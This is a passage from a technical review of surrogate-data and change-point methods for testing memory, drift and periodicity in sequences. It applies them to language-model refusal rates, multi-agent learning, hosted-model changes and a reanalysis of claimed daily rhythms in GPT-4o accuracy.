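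Analysts often use these tests to estimate memory length. Moore, Yan and Altmann (2022), in *Non-parametric power-law surrogates*, start at order 0 and raise the order until the test no longer rejects. If it rejects at every order, they conclude that a Markov model is presumably unsuitable. Drift in the AI model's behaviour could cause such rejections, since the null hypothesis assumes fixed transition probabilities. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2013) estimate the order with another randomisation test, based on conditional mutual information, and apply it to genes and the DNA between them.

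A statistically significant order can still have little practical effect. *Memory in network flows and its effects on spreading dynamics*, a 2013 study of travel and other pathways, found significant memory up to order four in passengers' air routes. Knowing the previous airport as well as the current one reduced the uncertainty about the next airport by 1.1 bits. Adding the airport before that reduced it by only another 0.3 bits.

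### The data needed for higher orders

The number of possible contexts grows quickly with the order. A yes/no record has 2 contexts at order 1 and 1,024 at order 10, and each must occur several times before shuffling what follows it can change much. Pethel and Hahs measured the resulting loss of power on simulated chains with four symbols. The true order was always one higher than the null hypothesis, and they chose chains in which the extra dependence was strong:

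| Order in the null hypothesis | Power, 50 symbols | 100 symbols | 200 symbols | 400 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Detecting weaker memory in a model would take a longer record. If the record is too short, raising the order until the test stops rejecting can therefore underestimate the model's memory.

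The surrogates still give far fewer false rejections than the standard chi-squared approximation. With 400 symbols and a true null hypothesis of order 4, tests at a nominal 5 per cent level rejected the null 74 per cent of the time with the approximation and 5 per cent of the time with surrogates.

The problem is far worse with words, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples. In a text of ordinary length, most triples occur only once, so copies that keep all of them can't differ much from the original. Someone who has only the text therefore needs surrogates that keep less of its structure. Someone who can re-run the language model can also test for longer memory by cutting its context to a fixed length.

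### A surrogate that keeps word frequencies and long memory

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Texts also have correlations over hundreds or thousands of words. Montemurro and Degli Esposti wanted surrogates with both properties. They describe their method as loosely analogous to AAFT:

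1. Count how often each word occurs and rank the words, with 1 for the most common. Replace every word in the text with its rank, and measure the long-memory exponent α of the resulting series by detrended fluctuation analysis.
2. Generate fractional Gaussian noise of the same length. This is a random Gaussian series whose correlations fade slowly, at a rate that the analyst sets through its own exponent, α₀.
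3. Sort the noise values. Give the lowest values to the most common word, as many as it has occurrences, the next lowest to the second most common word, and so on.
4. Put the words in the time order of the noise values they replaced.
5. Measure α for this new sequence. It is usually below α₀, because turning a continuous series into words loses some correlation. Adjust α₀ and repeat until α matches that of the original text.

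For example, suppose a text contains "the" three times, "cat" twice and "sat" once, and the noise values are −1.2, 0.3, −0.4, 1.1, 0.6 and −0.7. The three lowest values become "the", the next two become "cat" and the highest becomes "sat". In time order, the surrogate is "the cat the sat cat the".

Montemurro and Degli Esposti tried the method on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in English and Newton's *Principia Mathematica* in Latin. The surrogates had exactly the same word frequencies as the books and the same exponent over the range of lengths used to make them.

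They also applied it to a chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. DNA has only four symbols, so they did not need ranks. To measure α, they coded A and G as +1 and C and T as −1, a standard division by chemical type. Both the chromosome and its surrogate had an α of about 0.65 over distances from a hundred to a million bases. The surrogate also kept the exact share of each base, such as 29.1 per cent for A.

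These trials show that the algorithm reaches its targets, but they do not measure how often a test using these surrogates would reject a true null hypothesis.

The surrogates lose nearly everything else about the text, including grammar, common phrases and, in DNA, the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. They match a single exponent, whereas IAAFT is designed to match the autocorrelation at every lag. They also have no multifractal structure, in which small and large fluctuations scale differently. Montemurro and Degli Esposti suggest that a difference in multifractal structure between a text and its surrogates could reveal nonlinear, hierarchical or non-stationary mechanisms.

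The method also gives similar noise values to words with similar frequencies. The surrogate therefore has stretches of common words and stretches of rare ones, but the rare words in a stretch need not share a topic. Ordinary grammar or the clustering of topic words would be enough to make a real text differ from the surrogate, so a rejection is informative only if the statistic is insensitive to these features.

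### Shuffling words and shuffling sentences

Simple shuffles can help to locate the structure in a text. Montemurro and Degli Esposti compare several from earlier studies, in which natural texts typically had an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8:

| Copies | What they keep | Long-memory exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | Word frequencies | About 0.5, as for independent values |
| Sentences shuffled | Word frequencies and the order within each sentence | Substantially lower than in the original |
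| Zipf-preserving surrogate | Word frequencies and α | Same as in the original |

Shuffling the words in a text tests the null hypothesis that word order carries no information. This hypothesis should be rejected for every grammatical text, so rejecting it for a chatbot's answer is not evidence of unusual dynamics.

Shuffling sentences is a more useful control because it keeps each sentence intact. In a text of 100 sentences with 20 words each, 1,900 of the 1,999 neighbouring word pairs fall within a sentence, so they survive the shuffle. A statistic based on neighbouring words will barely change, so the analyst needs one that covers longer distances, such as α measured over several hundred words. In human texts, α falls when sentences are shuffled, which indicates that sentence order contributes to the texts' long memory.

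The position of certain sentences in a model's answers could also cause a rejection. Many answers open by restating the question and close with a summary. Shuffling would move these sentences into the middle, which could change a statistic sensitive to their position even if the other sentences had no particular order. The analyst can prevent this by shuffling only the sentences between the opening and closing ones.

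## What happens when the model's average behaviour drifts?

Suppose a researcher sends a model the same borderline request 1,000 times, each time in a fresh context. The model refuses 10 per cent of the first 500 calls and 20 per cent of the next 500, perhaps because the provider changed a safety filter halfway through. No answer depends on an earlier one, but because refusals are more common in the second half, a call that follows a refusal is slightly more likely than average to be refused too.

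The earlier record whose refusal rate jumped from 20 to 80 per cent had an autocorrelation of about 0.36 at short lags. Here it is only about 0.02, because the step is smaller. In shuffled copies of a record this long, the lag-1 autocorrelation has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 0.032. A one-sided shuffle test at the 5 per cent level would therefore detect the step only about 15 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the researcher would need about 16,000 calls.

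Comparing the refusal rates in the two halves works far better than the lag-1 test. The rates differ by 10 percentage points, which is more than four times the standard error of about 2.2 points. The lag-1 test is weak because the step adds a little correlation at hundreds of lags, and the test uses only one of them.

A shuffle test could also detect the step if its statistic were the difference in rate between the halves. Fewer than one shuffle in 50,000 would give a difference this large. The rejection would be due to the change in rate, though, not to memory.

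Phase randomisation also assumes stationarity, so a shift in a model's average score can make an FT or IAAFT test reject the null hypothesis. Whether it does depends on the size of the shift and on the test statistic.

### Agents that never met

Drift can do more damage when an analyst compares two streams to find out whether one agent influences another. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this damage using agents with no connection to each other. The agents learned by trial and error from rewards in either a social dilemma, where each agent chose whether to cooperate, or a race along a corridor, where the payoff depended on how many agents arrived together. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The agents began by acting at random, and their chance of a random action fell steadily to 2 per cent by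 about round 7,800.

Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired agents from separate runs, so the true influence was zero. For 2,000 pairs per game, they calculated the transfer entropy from agent Y to agent X:

$$T_{Y\to X}=\sum p(x_{t+1},x_t,y_t)\,\log_2\frac{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,y_t)}{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)}$$

where x_t and y_t are the agents' actions in round t, and the sum covers every combination of actions. It measures, in bits, how much Y's current action helps to predict X's next one when X's current action is already known. They compared each result with 200 copies in which they had shuffled Y's actions and left X's alone.

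A test at the 5 per cent level should have found influence in about 5 per cent of the pairs, but on the full runs it found it in 100 per cent of pairs from the social dilemma and 99.95 per cent of pairs from the race.

Suppose two unconnected agents, X and Y, each cooperate half the time in the first half of a run and never in the second. If neither has just cooperated, the chance that X cooperates next is 10 per cent. If Y has just cooperated and X hasn't, the run must still be in its first half, so the chance is 50 per cent. Y's action helps to predict X's because it indicates which half the run is in. Shuffling spreads Y's cooperation over the whole run and removes that information, so the recording has a higher transfer entropy than its shuffled copies.

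The median false result was 0.012 bits, which was stronger than some genuine links in the social dilemma. A cutoff high enough to remove every false positive would also have removed 21.7 per cent of the genuine links. The false-positive rate stayed at 100 per cent when each agent's exploration declined at its own rate. When Papadopoulos and Psannis kept exploration constant from the start, the rate fell to 23.5 per cent. Learning also changes an agent's behaviour, which may explain the remaining false positives.

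A further simulation used no agents, only independent zeros and ones. In one set of series, the probability of a one fell from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, averaging about 10 per cent, and the test flagged all 2,000 pairs. When the probability stayed constant at that average, the test flagged 5.8 per cent of pairs. It also flagged every pair in which one series rose while the other fell, and 73 per cent of pairs in which each series wandered up and down independently.

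The failure can therefore occur whenever the rates of two series both change. If the refusal rates of two hosted models both shifted during an audit, the models could likewise appear to influence each other.

### Circular shifts and shuffles within blocks

The simplest remedy is to discard the part of the record that drifts most. When Papadopoulos and Psannis analysed only the last 4,000 rounds, after exploration had reached its minimum, the false-positive rate fell to 3.05 per cent in the social dilemma but was still 11.8 per cent in the race.

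Papadopoulos and Psannis also tried circular shifts, which move one series along by a random number of rounds and wrap the values that fall off the end back to the beginning. This preserves almost all of the series' autocorrelation and breaks only its alignment with the other series. They had expected it to solve the problem, but the false-positive rates on full runs were 100 and 98.2 per cent. A circular shift moves the drift along with everything else, so in the shifted data Y's action no longer indicates X's stage of training.

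Strong autocorrelation causes a different problem for circular shifts. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain activity follows the sound of speech. Small shifts left the speech signal almost aligned with the original, so the shifted copies still correlated with the brain recording. They prefer to pair each brain recording with real speech from another part of the session. That approach needs the session to be roughly stationary, so it would not work for a drifting record.

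Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling Y's actions only within blocks of training time. They used 32 blocks of 375 rounds. Each shuffled copy then has the same decline from block to block as the recording, so Y's actions still indicate the stage of training in both. This method discarded no data and gave false-positive rates of 5.25 and 5.50 per cent.

A related method adds the block number to the information already known about X when calculating transfer entropy. The table calls this conditioning on time, and it also uses shuffles within blocks:

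| Method | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Race, four learners | Social dilemma, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, full run | 100% | 99.95% | Not reported |
| Circular shift, full run | 100% | 98.2% | Not reported |
| Shuffle, last 4,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
| Conditioning on time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

No method controlled false positives in the social dilemma with four learners. Papadopoulos and Psannis added this case to test whether the difference between the games came from the rules or the number of learners, and found that it came mostly from the number of learners. They have not identified what causes the remaining false positives. Continuing drift probably contributes, since 95.7 per cent of the late series with one learner passed a standard stationarity test, but only 43.7 per cent of those with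 four learners did.

Shuffling within blocks assumes that the rate is almost constant inside each one, so block length matters if the rate changes quickly. In simulations where the rate changed noticeably within blocks, the false-positive rate rose to 31.75 per cent. For the training runs, any number of blocks from 16 to 256 gave acceptable false-positive rates, whereas four blocks gave 78 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know how fast a hosted model changes has no training schedule to guide the choice of block length.

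A test that never reported influence would also have few false positives. To measure sensitivity, Papadopoulos and Psannis added a real link to pairs from the social dilemma by making X copy Y's previous action with a chosen probability. The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which each method detected influence:

| Probability of copying | Shuffle, full run | Shuffle, last 4,000 rounds | Conditioning on time | Shuffle within blocks |
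|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The full-run shuffle gives a positive result whether or not a link exists, so its 100 per cent detection rate doesn't show that it works. Among the usable methods, shuffling within blocks detected the most links at every strength shown, but all of them missed most links when the copying probability was 0.02 or below.

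This ranking applies to influence that acts from one round to the next. In another experiment, agents with slowly declining cooperation affected others through a shared signal. Analysing the last 4,000 rounds detected 57.5 per cent of these links, compared with 43.2 per cent for shuffling within blocks. Copies shuffled within blocks preserve slow changes, so the test treats any influence that travels through those changes as background.

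### Surrogates that keep a trend

*Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (Guarín, Delgado and Orozco, 2011) describes several other surrogates for drifting series, including the small-shuffle method of Nakamura and Small. To apply it, the analyst adds a random number to each value's position and sorts the values by the result. For example, positions 1 to 6 might become 1.9, 1.2, 3.1, 5.3, 4.6 and 5.9, which puts the values in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. Most values move by only a place or two.

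The null hypothesis is that the record is independent noise around a slow trend. In the record with 500 calls at each refusal rate, almost every refusal would stay on its own side of the step, so the step could not cause the test to reject the null hypothesis. But memory lasting many calls also survives the shuffle, so the test cannot detect it.

To test for nonlinear dynamics in a drifting series, an analyst can use the truncated Fourier method, which keeps the Fourier phases up to a cutoff frequency and randomises the rest. The surrogates then have the same slow trend and power spectrum as the original series. The null hypothesis is a slow trend plus a stationary linear process.

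*A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (Guarín López, Orozco Gutierrez and Delgado Trejos, 2010) extends the truncated Fourier method to non-Gaussian values. After randomising the phases, the new version puts the recorded values back in rank order, as AAFT does. The paper tests it on a linear oscillator whose period changes over time. The IAAFT test rejected its null hypothesis because of the changing period, while the truncated Fourier test and the new version did not reject theirs.

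| Surrogate | What the analyst randomises | What the test treats as background |
|---|---|---|
| Within-block shuffle | The order inside each block | Differences between blocks |
| Small shuffle | The order over a few neighbouring places | Slow trends and long memory |
| Truncated Fourier | Phases above the cutoff | Slow waves and all linear correlation |
| Truncated Fourier with the recorded values restored | Phases above the cutoff | The same, plus the distribution of values |

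The result depends heavily on the cutoff. If it is too high, the surrogates are nearly identical to the recording and the test misses real nonlinearity. If it is too low, the surrogates lose the trend and the test rejects for the same reason as IAAFT. Nakamura and colleagues start by randomising only the fastest 1 per cent of waves. They then lower the cutoff until the surrogates no longer match the recording's lag-1 autocorrelation, and use the last cutoff at which they still matched.

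Guarín and colleagues found that this rule works only for slow trends. With spikes or abrupt changes, the surrogates keep matching the autocorrelation as the cutoff falls, so the rule ends up randomising every phase. The researchers instead run the test with about ten cutoffs. If the spectrum has a strong peak, the lowest cutoff is just above it. Otherwise, it is the lowest one that preserves the recording's local average.

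A sudden step in a model's behaviour is hard to handle with any of the Fourier methods. The step's sharp edge depends on both high and low frequencies, so randomising the high-frequency phases blurs it. Keeping enough phases fixed to preserve the edge leaves less of the record to test.

### Documented changes in hosted models

Several of the best-documented changes in hosted models were sudden. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, gave four OpenAI models the same test over 18 months. The models had to predict the bandgap of a material, a property that affects how well it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. The table gives each model's average error in electronvolts and the largest departure from that average:

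| Model | Average error | Largest departure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43 per cent figure to a change on 20 November 2024 at the GPT-4o endpoint, the address where users send requests. The smaller departures are harder to interpret because they could include ordinary variation between runs.

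Faults in the service can have similar effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that degraded answers from its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The other two faults began in late August and affected how the models selected tokens.

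Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problem, which at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouting cut a request's chance of passing a test from 90 to 60 per cent. In the early stage, with 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate would have fallen by only 0.24 points, and detecting that reliably would have taken about 250,000 calls before the fault and as many after it. With 16 per cent misrouted, the pass rate would have fallen by 4.8 points, and about 700 calls on each side would have been enough.

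The routing fault could also have made successive answers correlated. If the wrong server handled one message, it was likely to handle the same user's next messages too. A shuffle test on one user's conversations could therefore have detected real dependence that the model itself did not cause. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, server load or the time of day, so its account does not support claims of a daily rhythm.

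Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different set of changes in spring 2026, to the software around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the tool discard earlier reasoning in some sessions. An instruction to write more briefly, in place from 16 to 20 April, reduced coding quality. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. None affected the API, through which programs send requests to the model, so a researcher who tested only the API would have found no change.

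Users can't rely on companies to announce such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first tokens, then compared the averages in neighbouring windows of 24 responses. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two others did not reply, so nobody outside the companies can confirm those changes.

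Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, about a fifth of three-month records would contain at least one. The true share could be higher, because they set a very strict threshold and ignored small shifts. The rate also varied widely between providers, with nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks and none in 6.9 at OpenAI.

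### Finding when the change happened

For changes like these, an analyst needs to know when the behaviour shifted and by how much. Change-point analysis estimates both, whereas a rejection from a shuffle or IAAFT test gives neither. The analyst can then compare the estimated date with a provider's release notes or fault reports.

If the record is complete but the date of the change is unknown, the analyst can split the record at every possible point and calculate the difference between the two sides each time. The test statistic is the largest difference, measured in standard errors. The analyst then runs the same search on shuffled copies, which corrects for testing many possible dates. For a record of 1,000 calls, this raises the threshold from about two standard errors to about three. The step from 10 to 20 per cent still passes, at more than four standard errors.

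Monitoring a model while it is in use requires a decision after each call. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes this for properties such as refusal behaviour and error rates. The alarm sounds at time

$$\tau=\inf\{t\ge 1: W_t>b\}$$

which is the first time that the detection statistic W_t exceeds a threshold b. One common choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as an alternative to their own windows. It adds up the evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

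$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(z_t)}{p_0(z_t)}\right)$$

Here z_t is the latest outcome, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities before and after the change. If the change is a rise in refusals from 10 to 20 per cent, each refusal adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to the running total and each answer subtracts 0.12. The total keeps falling back to zero at the old rate but rises by about 0.044 per call on average at the new one. With a threshold of 5, the alarm would sound about 100 calls after the change, and false alarms would occur about once every 6,000 calls.

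These calculations assume that calls are independent between changes. If refusals cluster within conversations, a single run of refusals could trigger the alarm. Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on earlier ones, rather than a change in the scores' overall distribution. A simpler option is to use one score per conversation.

After locating the changes, the analyst can split the record at those points and shuffle within each segment. In the example of 1,000 calls, this removes the extra autocorrelation of 0.02, so a rejection would be better evidence that one answer depends on another. A smaller or more gradual drift inside a segment could still cause a rejection.

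## Does a deployed model's accuracy follow daily and weekly rhythms?

A daily or weekly rhythm would change a model's behaviour repeatedly, rather than once as a new model version or a faulty server does, so the result of a test could depend on when a researcher ran it. Some users believe that chatbots get worse at busy times of day. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such a pattern in GPT-4o. The second version of their paper, *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, gives enough detail to check much of the analysis without the raw data.

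### The GPT-4o study

Tschisgale and Wulff sent one question from the German Physics Olympiad to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, with the same prompt and settings each time. The question gives four statements about how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits, and only one is true. The model earned 0.25 points for each statement it judged correctly, so scores ran from 0 to 1. In pilot tests, GPT-4o had neither nearly always solved this question nor nearly always failed it.

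The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260. Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten, which gave 693 points. A technical fault in early October left another nine points missing, and they filled these with the overall average to make a series of 702. Using a regression, they found no significant drift over the three months (p = 0.303).

They estimated the power spectrum with Welch's method, which cuts a record into overlapping segments, fades each segment out at both ends and averages the segments' spectra. This makes the spectrum less noisy but coarser. Each segment covered about 22 days, which gave 87 non-zero frequencies, 0.046 cycles per day apart.

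To decide which peaks were significant, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and recalculated the spectrum. Shuffling destroys all serial dependence, not only rhythms, so this test can mistake slow, irregular changes in accuracy for a rhythm, the error that Brookshire found in studies of attention. A peak counted as significant if it was higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled values at the same frequency. Six frequencies passed:

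| Period | Share of variance | Rhythm proposed as the source | Distance from it, in frequency steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 3.7% | 7 days | 0.1 |
| 5.5 days | 3.1% | 7 days | 0.9 |
| 30.9 hours | 3.3% | 28 hours | 1.8 |
| 21.0 hours | 3.9% | 21 hours | 0 |
| 9.6 hours | 3.3% | 11.2 hours | 8.1 |
| 8.6 hours | 3.0% | 8.4 hours | 1.5 |

The shares add up to 20.3 per cent, which Tschisgale and Wulff report as the periodic part of the variance. They also found that the sum of the six fitted waves varied by 0.139 points from peak to trough, or about 14 per cent of the scale.

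### The server-load explanation

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that demand could cause daily and weekly rhythms in accuracy. When servers are busy, a provider might keep response times down by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed version of the model, and either could make answers worse. Two studies found rhythms in demand, but these findings don't show whether accuracy follows them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, requests were lowest at 6–8 a.m. and highest at 3–4 p.m. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that daily and weekly patterns in demand persisted through a year of records, even as the total volume rose and fell.

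Because weekends differ from weekdays, Tschisgale and Wulff expected the weekly cycle to change the strength of the daily one. With time t in days, the simplest version is

$$\Big(a+b\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7}\Big)\cos 2\pi t=a\cos 2\pi t+\frac{b}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 8t}{7}+\frac{b}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 6t}{7}$$

where a is the average strength of the daily rhythm and b is how much that strength varies over the week. The product contains a 24-hour wave and two others, called sidebands, with periods of 21 and 28 hours. A daily rhythm that isn't a smooth wave would also contain waves of 12 and 8 hours, each with its own sidebands.

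This makes testing the explanation more specific than searching for any peak, and the spectrum does have a peak at 21.0 hours. The times of day also fit loosely, since average scores were highest at 09:00 German time, when most of North America is asleep. Tschisgale and Wulff call this reasoning speculative and point out that the snapshot may run on its own servers, and that providers can move requests between regions.

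### Peaks that constant accuracy would produce

The calculations from here on are not in the paper, but they use only its published figures. They start by assuming that GPT-4o's accuracy never changed and that all variation came from the randomness of its answers.

Testing 87 frequencies at the 5 per cent level would then produce about 4.4 false alarms on average. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would appear 27 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frequencies overlap somewhat, so the 27 per cent is approximate, but six peaks would not be unusual.

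The peaks are also about as high as chance would produce. On the scale the paper appears to use, random scatter puts an average of 3/175, or 1.7 per cent, of the variance at each frequency. When the record's six overlapping segments are averaged, one frequency in twenty should exceed about 1.77 times that level, or 3.0 per cent, by chance. The smallest peak in the table is 3.0 per cent of the variance.

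Any six peaks that pass such a threshold must therefore total at least 18 per cent. False alarms would average about 3.5 per cent each, since some exceed the threshold by more than others, so six of them would total about 21 per cent, close to the 20.3 per cent the paper reports. The same procedure would, on average, classify about 15 per cent of the variance as periodic for a model with constant accuracy.

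The reported 20.3 per cent is too high partly because these shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Fading out the ends of each segment spreads every wave over several neighbouring frequencies. The scale corrects for this at the top of a single peak, but with random scatter the shares at all 87 frequencies add up to about 150 per cent. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the 20.3 per cent to 13.5 per cent, which still includes the scatter that any six frequencies contain.

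The 14 per cent swing is not separate evidence because it comes from the same six waves. Adding the six highest waves in a random record would also produce a large swing.

Comparing the highest peak in the record with the highest peak in each control would have corrected for the number of frequencies. The highest of the six peaks has a share of 3.9 per cent. If accuracy were constant, roughly 40 per cent of records this long would have a peak at least that high somewhere in the spectrum. A peak would need a share of nearly 5 per cent to pass a 5 per cent test on the maximum.

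### The variance of the averages

The published standard deviations provide a second check, which doesn't depend on the spectrum. Let B be the variance of GPT-4o's underlying accuracy over time. The averages of ten answers should then have a variance of

$$V=\frac{0.260^2-B}{10}+B$$

The first term is the random scatter left after averaging ten answers, and the second is the real change in accuracy, which averaging does not reduce. If accuracy is constant, B is zero and V is 0.00676. If real changes make up 20 per cent of V, then V is about 0.0082.

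The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.0829 for the averages, so their variance is 0.0069. Allowing for the nine filled-in points raises it to about 0.0070. A variance estimated from about 700 averages has a standard error of roughly 5 per cent, or 0.0004. The observed variance is therefore well within the range expected for constant accuracy, and about three standard errors below the value needed for a 20 per cent share.

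Solving the equation for B suggests that real changes account for 2 or 3 per cent of the variance, but the figures are compatible with anything from no change to a share of about 14 per cent. These shares cover every kind of change in accuracy, including irregular drift, so a rhythm could only be part of them. The calculation assumes that the ten answers sent at the same time were independent, which is reasonable for separate calls.

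### How well the peaks match the prediction

Near matches are easy to get because the paper's formula allows any whole number of cycles per day, plus or minus any whole number of cycles per week. This makes every whole number of cycles per week a predicted frequency. These frequencies are only about three steps apart in the spectrum, so no peak can be more than 1.6 steps from the nearest predicted frequency.

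Tschisgale and Wulff focus mostly on the simplest combinations, which are easier to test. They attribute the mismatches to the spectrum's limited resolution and to leakage, the spread of a wave's power into neighbouring frequencies. This explanation works for the weekly pair, because a 7-day rhythm would appear at almost full height at 7.3 days and at about a third of that height at 5.5 days, and random scatter could account for the rest.

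Leakage doesn't explain the peak at 30.9 hours. A 28-hour rhythm would have 92 per cent of its full height at 27.6 hours, one of the available periods, but less than 1 per cent at 30.9 hours. Similarly, an 8.4-hour rhythm would have only 3 per cent of its full height at 8.6 hours. The paper's explanation for the 9.6-hour peak depends on an arithmetic error. It gives the sidebands of the 12-hour wave as 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but frequencies of 2 ± 1/7 cycles per day correspond to periods of 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

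The 21-hour peak is the best evidence for a rhythm, but its significance depends on how many periods Tschisgale and Wulff planned to test before they saw the spectrum. At a single frequency, chance would produce a peak that high about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they had planned to test only four periods (7 days and 28, 24 and 21 hours), the peak would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, with a p-value of about 0.03. The weekly peak would fall just short of significance, at about 0.055. If they had also planned to test the 12- and 8-hour waves and their sidebands, ten periods in all, the p-value for the 21-hour peak would rise to about 0.07.

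There is also no significant peak at 24 hours, which is hard to reconcile with server load. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the daily rhythm varies too much over the week to produce one. But in the equation above, the sidebands are higher than the 24-hour peak only if b is more than twice a. The factor in brackets is then negative for part of the week, which reverses the daily pattern, so GPT-4o would do better in the morning on some days and worse on others. A rhythm that only weakened at weekends would still produce a 24-hour peak. Even if the rhythm disappeared on Saturdays and Sundays, that peak would have about eight times the power of either sideband.

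The averages by weekday and hour don't establish whether accuracy follows a daily or weekly rhythm. Scores were highest on Wednesdays at 09:00 and lowest on Tuesdays at 03:00. But with 56 combinations of weekday and hour, and about 125 answers in each, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.11 points even if accuracy never changed.

### Tests that could settle it

Phase randomisation cannot test whether accuracy follows a daily or weekly rhythm, because FT and IAAFT surrogates keep the peaks in the spectrum. An analyst who uses Welch's method might not notice, because the method works on shorter segments and its estimate would vary a little from one surrogate to the next, making the comparison look like a real test. But the surrogates' values would scatter around the height of the recording's peak, so the recording would rarely stand out.

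Testing the highest peak in the spectrum across all frequencies can address the claim, but if the test uses shuffled copies of the data, slow, irregular changes in accuracy can still be mistaken for a rhythm. Shuffled copies have a flat spectrum on average, so the threshold is about the same at every frequency. Slow changes raise the real spectrum at long periods, where it can then exceed that threshold.

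Louca and Doebeli (2015), in *Detecting cyclicity in ecological time series*, used a null hypothesis with a smooth spectrum to deal with this problem in records of population sizes. They analysed about 1,700 series, testing each against white noise and also against an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck state-space model. In that model, a hidden value drifts at random but is always pulled back towards its average, and each measurement adds independent error. For evenly spaced data, the expected spectrum is proportional to

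$$S(f)=v\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1-2\varphi\cos(2\pi f\Delta)+\varphi^2}+e$$

Here f is the frequency, Δ is the time between measurements, φ is the correlation between successive hidden values, v is their variance and e is the variance of the measurement error. The curve falls smoothly from low to high frequencies and has no peaks. The analyst fits it to the recording, simulates many series from the fitted model and checks whether any peak in the recording is higher than the simulated series would plausibly produce. Louca has also published example code that runs both tests with the R package peacots.

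For GPT-4o, this matters most for the weekly pair. Suppose random fluctuations that persisted for about two days made up only 5 per cent of the variance in its accuracy. The expected power at 7.3 days would rise by about a third, and the chance of passing the shuffle threshold there would rise from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent, even without a weekly cycle.

Tschisgale and Wulff have released their data and code, so anyone could apply both tests to the original record. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis or a formal reply.

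Fresh data would be more convincing, because the researchers could fix the frequencies before collecting any. Twelve weeks of measurements every three hours contain a whole number of cycles for all four main periods. With ten answers each time and a correction for four tests, such a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rhythm that made up 2 per cent of the variance, which is a wave that rises and falls by about 0.017 points around the average. A repeat of the original study could therefore easily confirm or rule out a 20 per cent share.

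Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting answers every hour for at least a week to get a fair average. That would balance out any daily and weekly highs and lows, but a single week can't show whether a weekly pattern repeats. To test the cause, they suggest repeating the measurements on a local model whose servers nobody else uses. If server load causes the rhythm, the local model shouldn't have one.

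### Daily scores from GardenBench

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) measured many more tasks, but only once a day. Their benchmark has just over 100 pass/fail tests, such as identifying birds in photographs, decoding ciphers and solving logic puzzles. They ran it on models from seven providers, most of them daily, at 2 a.m. Eastern Standard Time and reported results for 17–31 August 2026.

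Scores varied from day to day, and rankings changed. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance varies meaningfully between days and that models may both improve and degrade after release. They found no consistent upward or downward trend for any model.

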